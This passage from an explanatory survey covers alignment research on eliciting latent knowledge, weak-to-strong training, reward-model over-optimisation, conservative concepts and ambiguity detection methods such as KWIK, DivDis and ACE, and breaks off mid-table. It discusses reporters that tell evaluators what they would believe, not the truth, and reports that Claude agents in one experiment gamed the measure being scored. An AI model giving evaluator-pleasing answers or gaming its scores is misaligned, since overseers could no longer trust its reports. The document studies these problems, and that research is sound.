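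Penalising complexity should help because the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to locate some human concepts inside the predictor. But the size of the human model is fixed, while the translator may get longer as the predictor gets more detailed. For example, counting the people in a room takes a much more complex translator if the predictor represents atoms or fields rather than solid objects. With a large enough predictor, the simulator becomes the shorter of the two. The problem may be worse for language models, because training on human writing has probably already given them a good model of human judgement, which a simulator could reuse with little added complexity.

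Penalising computation is more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to interpret the whole scene as a person would, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, looking up an answer could take more work than reasoning about an easy scene as a person would. The penalty favours the translator only if the training questions are slow to answer by human reasoning but quick to answer by translation. An encrypted message wouldn't help, since neither reporter could read it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone could build a suitable set of questions.

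One variant penalises a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator normally has to wait for the finished video. In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, the viewer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will think so can therefore finish before the translator, and it will be wrong if the robber steals the diamond.

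Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two robberies are almost identical but only one leaves a visible trace, the simulator reports tampering only in that one, which should make people suspicious. But a reporter could instead learn to give whatever answers pass every consistency check people can apply. The computation this takes depends mostly on the people and their checks, so for a large enough predictor it may again be less than translating requires. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and it is the least convincing of their counterexamples because nobody has shown how a reporter would find such answers with little computation.

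Another idea is to favour reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state and not just on the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses submitted proposals, describes a reporter that would pass such a test without translating anything. It uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among stories a person would consider compatible with the video.

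### What feedback alone can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible score on its training objective in every set of circumstances under consideration. They prove two main results about a system whose score comes from an evaluator:

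- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce a simulator instead of an honest system.

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. "The code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" both fit all the labels, but the two concepts differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

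The first result follows almost directly from the definitions. An honest system loses points wherever the evaluator is wrong, so it can't have the highest score. The second is a version of the counting argument for underdetermination, and it assumes an indifferent training method. Real training methods have inductive biases, so the theorem doesn't establish which of the two systems they would produce. It does show that correct feedback is not enough without a helpful bias or evidence from inside the system. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the difficulty of translating between descriptions in terms of atoms and descriptions in terms of diamonds.

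### What students learn from weaker teachers

Researchers simulate a fallible rater by training a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker one, the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 study which found that a GPT-4-level student could recover a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher. The student had not simply learned to predict the teacher's answers, although doing so would have fit the labels perfectly.

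This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the student prefers the truth. According to the same paper, earlier explanations assume that the student can represent more than the teacher, that its training constrains it more, or that training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small language models on contradictory data and linked their preference for correct answers to how hard the errors were to compress. Each random error has to be learned as a separate exception, but errors that follow a rule, as people's often do, can be as easy to learn as the truth.

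In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) trained language models on imperfect mathematics solutions, database queries and answers to instructions written by smaller models. They found that the larger models kept some of the smaller models' errors and dropped others. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on every task, but much worse than the same models trained on correct solutions.

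Comparisons from an equally unreliable judge hardly improved these students. When Ye and colleagues let direct preference optimisation change a student a lot, the student learned the judge's errors, and when they limited the change, the student could not unlearn the errors it already had. The same comparisons were more useful for cleaning the training data. Whenever the judge preferred the student's answer to the original demonstration, the researchers replaced the demonstration with that answer, then trained a new student on the revised set. This worked better than direct preference optimisation, including in a test where people working under time pressure supplied the demonstrations and comparisons.

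The kind of errors in the labels matters more than the number. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labelled the data itself by looking for labels that fitted together. Models given examples with these labels did substantially better than models given equally accurate labels with random errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple type of student, that only some of a teacher's errors pass to the student and that the best teacher depends on the student.

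The highest reported recovery comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an April 2026 experiment with two small models. On a scale where 0 means the student is no better than its teacher and 1 means the student reaches its full ability, two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week of adapting known methods. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But the agents could test their ideas against known answers, which designers don't have when a task is beyond their raters. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the measure in unexpected ways. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain did not carry over to production.

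### Training on easy questions

Designers can avoid most labelling mistakes by using only questions that people find easy, as they would when training the reporter in the vault. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not bring consistent gains across the full range of difficulty. This could be because the models couldn't do the harder tasks, so the result is weak evidence about which rule they had learned.

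In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that question more directly. They gave a language model correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and tried to get it to identify the correct ones. Some methods used no labels, while another trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal features, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger.

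The researchers then picked one solution to each problem at random and added a remark that a character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted a set of political statements more by political leaning than by accuracy, even when the researchers asked about accuracy in the prompt.

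A remark that someone agrees is close to "a person would approve", but the methods only had to detect the approval, not predict it. The result shows that approval can be easier to find in a model than truth, but not that the model contained a full human simulator. Canavan and colleagues also found a case where easy labels carried over well to a different task. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on number comparisons ranked a safe series of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% in an 8-billion-parameter model. They did not test fine-tuning methods, which might do better or worse.

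*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's ability to simulate evaluators. During training, the model learns from evaluators of different quality and is told how good each one is. In use, it should answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. A model that has learned how judgements change as evaluators improve might extend the trend correctly. But no ideal evaluator provides feedback during training, so the feedback is equally consistent with a model that takes "ideal" to mean the best evaluator it has seen.

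## Conservative concepts that exclude odd cases

When feedback isn't enough to determine which rule a person meant, a system can use a conservative concept, which stays close to typical examples that people have approved and excludes odd cases. The system will reject some things its owner would have liked, but it is less likely to produce something its owner would hate.

### Between the simplest concept and the smallest

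Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, starts with a number game like Tenenbaum's. Someone answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. At least four rules fit:

| Rule | Numbers it accepts | New numbers it allows |
|---|---|---|
| odd numbers | no limit | −1, 9^999 and endlessly many others |
| odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
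| primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | none |

"Odd numbers" is the simplest rule, and the list of examples alone is the smallest set. A conservative learner would choose one of the two concepts in between. It favours small sets because wrongly accepting a case is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Unlike the size principle, this preference doesn't depend on where the examples came from.

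Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. Suppose it records only length, the screwdrivers are 15 to 25 cm long, and the other objects, such as brooms and spades, are all longer than 60 cm. A classifier with one threshold at 40 cm sorts all 20,000 objects correctly, but it also accepts a 1 mm screwdriver. A classifier that memorises the 10,000 screwdriver lengths accepts only exact matches, so with precise enough measurements the system could never make a new screwdriver. The rule "between 14 and 26 cm" needs a second threshold, but it allows new screwdrivers and excludes tiny ones.

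### Search goes to the edge

A system that searches for the cheapest object its concept accepts will make a 1 mm screwdriver, even if no hardware shop stocks one, because short tools use less steel. With the conservative rule, the cheapest accepted object is 14 cm long, which is still at the edge of the concept but long enough for people to use.

Taylor and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's observation that if an objective depends on only some variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a system that looks for the cheapest screwdriver but doesn't record hardness may choose one made of something very soft.

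Recording more properties doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the system records ten and accepts any object within the observed range on each. The cheapest acceptable object could be as short, thin, light and soft as the most extreme examples, even though no single example combined these extremes. If each range runs from −1 to 1, an object that is extreme in all ten properties lies √10, or about 3.2, units from the centre, while an object that is extreme in one and at the midpoint on the rest lies 1 unit away.

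Adversarial examples are inputs found by searching for a classifier's confident mistakes. Producing whatever a trained classifier rates most highly is the same kind of search, and the brooms and spades in the training set don't represent the odd objects it finds. Designers can label some of those objects and retrain, but people may find them hard to judge, and Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that networks trained this way still had other adversarial examples.

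Requiring new objects to be indistinguishable from real examples can be too strict. A system may be able to distinguish shades of paint more finely than it can mix them, and would then reject everything it could make.

### Over-optimised reward models

The same problem arises when language models search for answers that a learned reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of it. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then searched for answers that a small model scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

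They measured the amount of search by the KL divergence K, which describes how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. Choosing the best of n answers gives

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d = √K, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the search early.

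*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Reward models improve slowly as they are trained on more comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Each small model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest gold score it reached at any amount of search grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40% when M increases from 600 to 300,000.

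In their theory, this happens because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If the comparisons give no information about other answers, a system can do no better than choose the best of those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so on this account, designers should let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

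Real reward models generalise to answers they haven't seen, so the theory leaves out much of what they learn. A curve based on ln M fitted the smallest model almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that returns diminish steeply than of why they do. Aouad and colleagues also chose the pairs without looking for answers that would mislead the reward model, and comparisons aimed at those answers might be far more useful.

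### Penalising wrong acceptances

In the discussion below the Arbital article, one reader asks whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives, which are cases it accepts wrongly. Another comment suggests a formula for training one:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × false-positive rate + (1 − λ) × false-negative rate + λ × complexity.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity matters, and a wrong acceptance costs 100 times as much as a wrong rejection.

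This formula would not exclude the 1 mm screwdriver. The 40 cm threshold produces no false positives on the training data, so weighting them 100 times as heavily adds no penalty. The extra weight moves the boundary only where labelled positives and negatives are hard to separate. A reply in the discussion makes a similar point, that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about.

The objection is right about a broader kind of penalty, which grows with every possible object a concept accepts, labelled or not. A learner with that penalty would prefer "between 14 and 26 cm" to "under 40 cm". But the learner needs a way to measure how many possible objects a concept covers, and the result depends on how the learner describes objects.

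### Drawing a boundary around the positives

One-class classification learns from positive examples alone. *Subspace Support Vector Data Description* (2018) explains that engineers use it when negative examples are rare or expensive, as with faults in motors. Some methods estimate how common each kind of case is, others test how well a model can reconstruct a case, and others draw a boundary directly.

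Support vector data description, a well-known boundary method, looks for a small sphere around the positive examples. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) gives the quantity it minimises:

R² + (1/νm) × (ξ₁ + … + ξₘ).

R is the sphere's radius, m is the number of examples, and ξᵢ is the amount by which example i's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², or 0 if the example is inside. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, determines how large the penalty is for leaving examples outside the sphere.

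Suppose 99 screwdrivers have lengths spread from 15 to 25 cm, and somebody has labelled a 40 cm chisel as the hundredth. A sphere that covers all 100 tools has a radius of 12.5 cm and an objective value of 12.5², or about 156. A sphere that leaves out the chisel has a radius of 5 cm, and ξ for the chisel is 20² − 5² = 375. If ν is 0.1, the smaller sphere has an objective value of 25 + 375/10 = 62.5, so the method leaves the chisel out. If ν is 0.01, the value is 25 + 375 = 400, so the method includes the chisel and every length between 25 and 40 cm.

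In the deep version, a neural network learns features that bring the positive examples close together, so designers no longer have to choose the features. But they must stop the network from giving every input the same features, which would shrink the sphere to a point and accept everything.

A serious objection to all these methods is that what counts as typical depends on the features used to describe the cases. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that the problem remains even with perfect knowledge of how common each case is. Suppose the density of tools is 0.06 per centimetre at a length of 10 cm and 0.04 at 20 cm, so the shorter tools seem more typical. If we measure the natural logarithm of length instead, the densities become 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 and 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, so the longer tools seem more typical. The tools themselves haven't changed, just as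 the stones are the same whether people describe them using "green" or "grue".

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of detectors built on ordinary classifiers. These detectors flag a case if the classifier is uncertain or if the case's features are far from those seen in training, but neither directly tests whether the case comes from a different source than the training data. A classifier that separates screwdrivers from brooms by length may have no feature for material, so a chocolate screwdriver would look typical and get a confident answer. Larger models and more data did not fix the mismatch.

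Suitable features can still make typicality useful. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. The network predicts less accurately on unusual answers, so its error measures how odd an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. Yu and colleagues let it choose among up to 512 answers to each question. The table shows the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512:

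| Questions | Reward alone | Reward minus oddness | Least odd answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the damage from searching more on all three sets. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model altogether. The choice of features mattered too. When the researchers used features from a random network on the school problems, accuracy with 512 answers never rose above 74.9%.

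Some of the benefit may come from penalizing bad formatting. In the example Yu and colleagues discuss, the penalty demoted a long, wrong answer that also ignored the required format. The results don't show how well the method would catch a wrong answer that looked ordinary.

### Accepting only what every plausible hypothesis accepts

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could contain only the unambiguously positive cases. A learner would keep every plausible hypothesis and accept a case only if it fit all of them. If it kept the first three rules in the number game, it would accept 7, 11 and 17 but would reject 9 or ask about it, because 9 is not prime.

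If the hypotheses include the rule the person meant, this learner never accepts a case that the person would reject. But this guarantee may be of little use if the learner keeps too many hypotheses. Once it also keeps the bare list as a hypothesis, it accepts no new number. In the sixteen-object world, a learner that kept every extension that fits the labels would reject every unlabelled object. If the learner keeps too few hypotheses, the person's rule may not be among them, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, if none of the hypotheses mentions what a tool is made of, they could all accept the chocolate screwdriver.

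### Scoring by the most pessimistic judge

A designer can apply a similar test to reward models by training several and distrusting answers that only some of them like. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. Suppose five reward models give answer A scores of 9, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and give answer B scores of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2:

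| Combined score | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.4 | A |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.6 | 2.28 | B |

When the scores from several reward models are averaged, one model's high score can be enough to make an answer win. Coste and colleagues tested two more cautious ways of combining the scores and saw no over-optimisation when choosing among as many as 12,500 answers, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong, whereas averaging did lead to over-optimisation with wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large and made the results noticeably worse.

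Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used mostly human preferences, whereas Coste and colleagues had used labels from another model. Their reward models were similarly accurate on ordinary held-out data but gave different scores to the answers that search found. Combining models helped more when they had differed since the start of training than when they differed only in the final stage. Taking the lowest score worked less well than other ways of combining the scores.

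Some errors remained because all the models shared them. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants trained to be helpful overused standard formats. Models that learn from the same raters will tend to share those raters' mistakes, such as approving a room where the clutter is hidden under the bed.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Five judges might all give a padded answer an 8 because it deserves an 8, or because it deserves a 3 and every judge overrates padding by 5. The scores and the level of agreement are the same in both cases, so finding the error takes outside evidence or further assumptions.

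Adding more judges has a limited effect. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error of the mean of J judges has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ at 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Searching through more answers then makes the remaining error more likely to determine which one wins.

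### Burritos and conservative plans

In Arbital's burrito problem, an AI sees five burritos and five other objects and has to make a new burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the examples need not exclude poison. Showing the AI a burrito with botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin, and showing it both may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. But the five good burritos contain none of these, so a concept that covers only burritos similar to those five could exclude all three, along with poisons that the designers never thought of.

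A conservative concept can exclude poisoned burritos only if the AI represents what the burritos contain. The concept has to apply to the burritos themselves, not to images of them. The AI also needs to know which differences matter. If all five example burritos happened to contain beef, a very small concept would exclude bean burritos along with poisoned ones.

Conservative planning applies the same idea to the way a system reaches its goal. A system asked to make a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble it. In a video game where human players only walk, an agent that could fly would still move a box along the ground.

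The argument for conservative concepts is that they could limit the damage from a flaw elsewhere in the design. Suppose a measure meant to prevent large side effects has a loophole that allows the system to turn all nearby matter into pink cars. The system's plan might include taking stars apart for material, which a conservative concept could rule out because it is unlike anything in the plans people had approved.

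A conservative planner can still choose a terrible plan if the plan is ordinary. Arbital accepts that such a planner, asked to produce smiles, might give people heroin, since that drug already exists, and it presents conservatism as only one safeguard among several. A powerful search might also find a dangerous case inside a conservative concept. Arbital suggests treating a case as odd if it is the only one in the concept with some special property the search is looking for. But any planned event is special because the system planned it, so this definition could exclude everything.

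### When people want something new

Conservatism can also exclude what people most want. Taylor and colleagues mention using AI to look for a cure for Parkinson's disease, and a cure will have to differ in some way from the treatments that have failed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes the same problem in language models, where an overly pessimistic reward model underrates good behaviour and training then excludes it. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for penalising all unusual answers equally, including better ones.

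Arbital replies that a system could propose an unusual step when it has clear advantages and flag it for a person to check. This is reasonable for nanomachines in a kitchen, because anyone would question them. It helps less with a new molecule whose effects nobody can predict. For that task, a designer could allow the molecule to be new but require ordinary methods for testing it. Someone would still have to decide which parts of the task should stay ordinary, and the answer would differ for screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative concept" is a natural category.

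## Detecting ambiguity and asking the person

A conservative learner rejects unusual cases, including some that its owner would have wanted. It could ask about them instead, but its owner won't want to answer a question about every object in the house. The learner therefore has to identify inductive ambiguities, which are new cases where hypotheses that fit the examples give different answers.

A single trained network is bad at detecting these cases because it has learned only one rule and has no other to compare it with. Taylor and colleagues discuss alternatives. A classifier could track its uncertainty about how much light levels matter, and would then be uncertain about exactly the ambiguous photographs in the tank story, but only if its designers had thought of light as a variable. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of labels that contains the right one about 95% of the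 time. An ambiguous case will usually get several labels, but one error in twenty is too many when a single error could be disastrous.

### Asking when the remaining rules disagree

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a stricter standard, called KWIK after the title. Cases arrive one at a time, and the learner either answers each one or says "I don't know" and is then given the right answer. It must never answer wrongly, apart from a small allowed chance of failure when the feedback is noisy, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The guarantee holds for any order of cases, even one chosen by an opponent, so it still holds when the learner's actions change which cases it sees later.

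For a finite set of N rules and reliable answers, a simple procedure meets this standard:

1. Start with all N rules.
2. When a case arrives, work out what each remaining rule says about it.
3. If they all agree, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, ask the person, then drop every rule that was wrong.

Two rules that disagree can't both be right, so every question removes at least one. If the true rule is in the set, it always stays. After N − 1 questions, at most one rule is left, so the learner doesn't need to ask any more.

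Suppose a robot has seen its owner throw away an old newspaper that was lying on the floor. The owner means "throw away whatever is out of date," but the example also fits "throw away paper" and "throw away whatever is on the floor."

| Next case | "Paper" | "On the floor" | "Out of date" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New letter on the desk | throw away | keep | keep | asks, hears "keep", drops "paper" |
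| New lamp on the table | dropped | keep | keep | keeps it |
| Clean sock on the floor | dropped | throw away | keep | asks, hears "keep", drops "on the floor" |
| Expired yoghurt in the fridge | dropped | dropped | throw away | throws it away |

The robot asked two questions, which is the most that three rules can require. If the yoghurt had come first, one question would have been enough, because only under the right rule is it thrown away. In active learning, the learner chooses which cases to ask about. If it could always choose a case that split the remaining rules in half, it would need only 10 questions for 1,024 rules, whereas a KWIK learner, which takes cases as they come, might need 1,023.

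A learner that guesses when it should say "I don't know" may never discover its mistake. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing among three routes, where the cost of each stretch of road depends on known features with unknown weights. The agent tries the middle route, which costs 13, and finds weights that fit all the costs it has observed. Using these weights, it predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other routes, so it keeps taking the middle one, although the top route costs only 12. A KWIK learner would recognize that the observed costs don't determine the cost of one stretch of the top route, and would try that route.

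### When the true rule is not in the set

Suppose the robot finds a ten-year-old concert ticket that has fallen off the wall. The ticket is paper, it is on the floor and it is out of date, so all three rules agree and the robot throws it away without asking. But the owner was keeping it as a souvenir. The owner had in mind the rule "out of date, unless it's a souvenir", which was not among the three.

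KWIK's guarantee against wrong answers assumes that the true rule is in the set. If it isn't, the limit on questions still holds, but KWIK's answers can be wrong. The procedure can detect the problem only if it eliminates every rule, which never happens with yes-or-no answers. It asks only when the remaining rules predict different answers, so at least one rule matches whatever the person answers. The robot ends up with one rule and no more questions, just as it would if that rule were right. If the owner could also answer "put it in the drawer", an answer that no rule had predicted would reveal that the true rule was missing from the set.

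Taylor and colleagues want a learner that detects when none of its rules fits the world well. They cite a 2011 variant of KWIK that allows for some cases of this kind, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the rules are simple weighted sums. Checking a few of the cases on which all the rules agree would take fewer labels, but it works poorly for rare exceptions. A robot that checked one such case in twenty would throw away 19 souvenirs, on average, before it asked about one.

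### What it costs never to be wrong

A larger set of rules is more likely to include the true one, but it also requires more questions. In the sixteen-object world, a learner that keeps all 65,536 possible extensions has to ask about every object, so asking questions doesn't remove the need for an inductive bias.

A learner can need all N − 1 questions when it considers rules like "grue". Suppose it considers the rule that all emeralds are green and, for each of the next 1,000 days, a rule that emeralds are green if first examined before that day and blue otherwise. Each day, exactly one remaining rule predicts that the new emerald is blue, so the learner has to ask. If every emerald is green, it will ask 1,000 questions.

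Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of questions. Their learner counts how many rules give each answer. If the smaller group has at least √N rules, it asks, and otherwise it goes with the majority. Before its first mistake, each question removes at least √N rules, so it can ask at most √N times. A mistake leaves fewer than √N rules, which the ordinary procedure can then sort out with fewer than √N further questions. The total is at most 2√N. With k mistakes allowed, a similar method needs at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) questions. For 10,000 rules, this gives:

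| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 40 |

In the emerald example, this learner would predict "green" every day without asking, since only one rule in about a thousand predicts a different color. Most people would do the same. But the method assumes that the learner finds out about every mistake, and it counts all mistakes as equally bad. A robot that throws away a souvenir may never find out that this was a mistake, and if it does, it can't get the souvenir back.

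### Getting a neural network to hold two rules

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a method that makes one neural network learn several rules, since a network doesn't come with a list of them to compare. In the paper's running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule about the animal and a rule about the background both fit these pictures, and one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

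The network has a shared part that extracts features and two or more output heads, each of which turns those features into its own answer. All the heads learn to give the right labels on the labelled pictures. They also see unlabelled pictures of the kind the system will meet later, where training pushes their answers apart. The method minimises

label errors of all heads + λ₁ × shared information + λ₂ × imbalance.

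λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. The imbalance term penalises a head for giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same answer. The shared information is the mutual information between two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. It is 0 when the answers are independent. If cows and camels are equally common, and so are grass and sand, it is 1 bit when the heads always agree.

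It is also 1 bit when the heads always disagree. This is deliberate, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another is still using the same feature. An animal head and a background head would agree on about half of a well-mixed set of pictures.

The system then ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree about them, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. The experiments usually used 16 labels, though one was enough in a test with digits and vehicles. A person could also look at which part of a picture each head relies on, which requires no new labels.

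### What DivDis achieved

Lee and colleagues tested this on data where a spurious feature predicted every training label. In the bird task, every labelled water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. The table shows accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature each method did worst on, such as water birds over land:

| Label, with the feature that matched it in training | Chance | Ordinary training | Better of two earlier methods | DivDis |
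|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird, with background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Slightly open mouth, with lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness, with a smile | 50.0% | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Whether two sentences contradict, with words like "never" | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

The comparison with earlier methods is a little unfair, because those methods give more weight to the rare labelled examples that break the coincidence, and here there were none. They also didn't use the unlabelled pictures. Two other tests are more informative. On the bird task, choosing between two separately trained networks gave 36.0%, so the gain came from making the heads differ. On the bird task and one of the face tasks, DivDis with 4 new labels did better than two methods of further training with 128 labels.

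The gains were smaller where the coincidence was less artificial. Chest X-rays of people with a collapsed lung often show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. For patients without a drain, the chance that the system ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

The method can also miss a rule. In one test, four small pictures were shown side by side, and each predicted the label. A network with four heads learned the rule for the easiest picture with 99.4% accuracy, but its best head for the hardest picture scored 53.4%, close to chance. If no head has learned the feature that the intended rule depends on, labels can only be used to pick the least bad head.

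### Why the unlabelled data must break the coincidence

Suppose the unlabelled pictures also show only cows on grass and camels on sand. Any head that gets the labelled pictures right will then give the same answers on the unlabelled ones, whether it uses the animal or the background. Training can't separate the two rules, and the system has no picture, such as a cow on sand, that it could use to ask the person which rule they meant. If training forces the heads to disagree anyway, at least one of them will get ordinary cows wrong.

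The system needs pictures in which some of the features appear without the others, but nobody has to label or identify these pictures. This is easier than collecting labelled counterexamples, and a deployed system may encounter such pictures in its ordinary work. But somebody still has to collect pictures from places where these cases are likely to occur, and a system that acts on the first unusual case it encounters has no collection to learn from.

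### Disagreeing on only some of the cases

The animal and background rules may disagree on few of the unlabelled pictures. If they disagree on only 10%, and each rule's answers split evenly, the correct pair of heads shares about 0.53 bits of information. DivDis penalises this pair and pushes the heads to disagree on more pictures, including some that aren't ambiguous.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address this by asking for disagreement on only part of the unlabelled data. ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", where concept extrapolation means extending a concept to cases in which the features that used to define it come apart. The designers set a lower limit on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled cases on which the two rules differ. With 1,000 unlabelled bird pictures and a limit of 10%, training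 repeats these steps:

1. Find the 50 pictures that the current heads are most likely to label "land bird" and "water bird" respectively.
2. Find the 50 that they are most likely to label the other way round.
3. Train the heads to give those answers more confidently, while still fitting the labelled pictures.

The method puts no pressure on the other 900 pictures. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two heads give to an answer, the quantity it minimises, leaving out the weights, is

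label errors of both heads
+ average over the first 50 of [−log P₁(land) − log P₂(water)]
+ average over the second 50 of [−log P₁(water) − log P₂(land)].

The heads thus build on whatever small differences they start with. Training them towards definite answers also moves their boundaries into gaps between clusters of pictures. This helps if the boundaries of human concepts lie in such gaps, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests.

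Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss as long as the limit is no higher than the true rate for each kind of disagreement. For DivDis, this holds only when the two rules are statistically independent on the unlabelled data, and for a third method, D-BAT, only when they disagree on every case. The proof doesn't show that training will find the correct pair, since other pairs may have an equally low loss. The correct pair also has the lowest possible loss under ordinary training, because it fits all the labels, but so do two copies of the wrong rule.

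### How ACE compares

The tests used six datasets, including birds, faces and pairs of sentences, in which two features always went together in the labelled data. They covered mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a limit of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. ACE with a limit of 50% did best at rates of 50% or more, but did badly below that. DivDis did best around 50%. These scores assume a perfect choice of which head matches which feature, so they measure whether the heads learned both rules and leave out the effort of asking.

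In another test, a few labelled birds did appear over the wrong background:

| Method | Type of bird | Background | Type of bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
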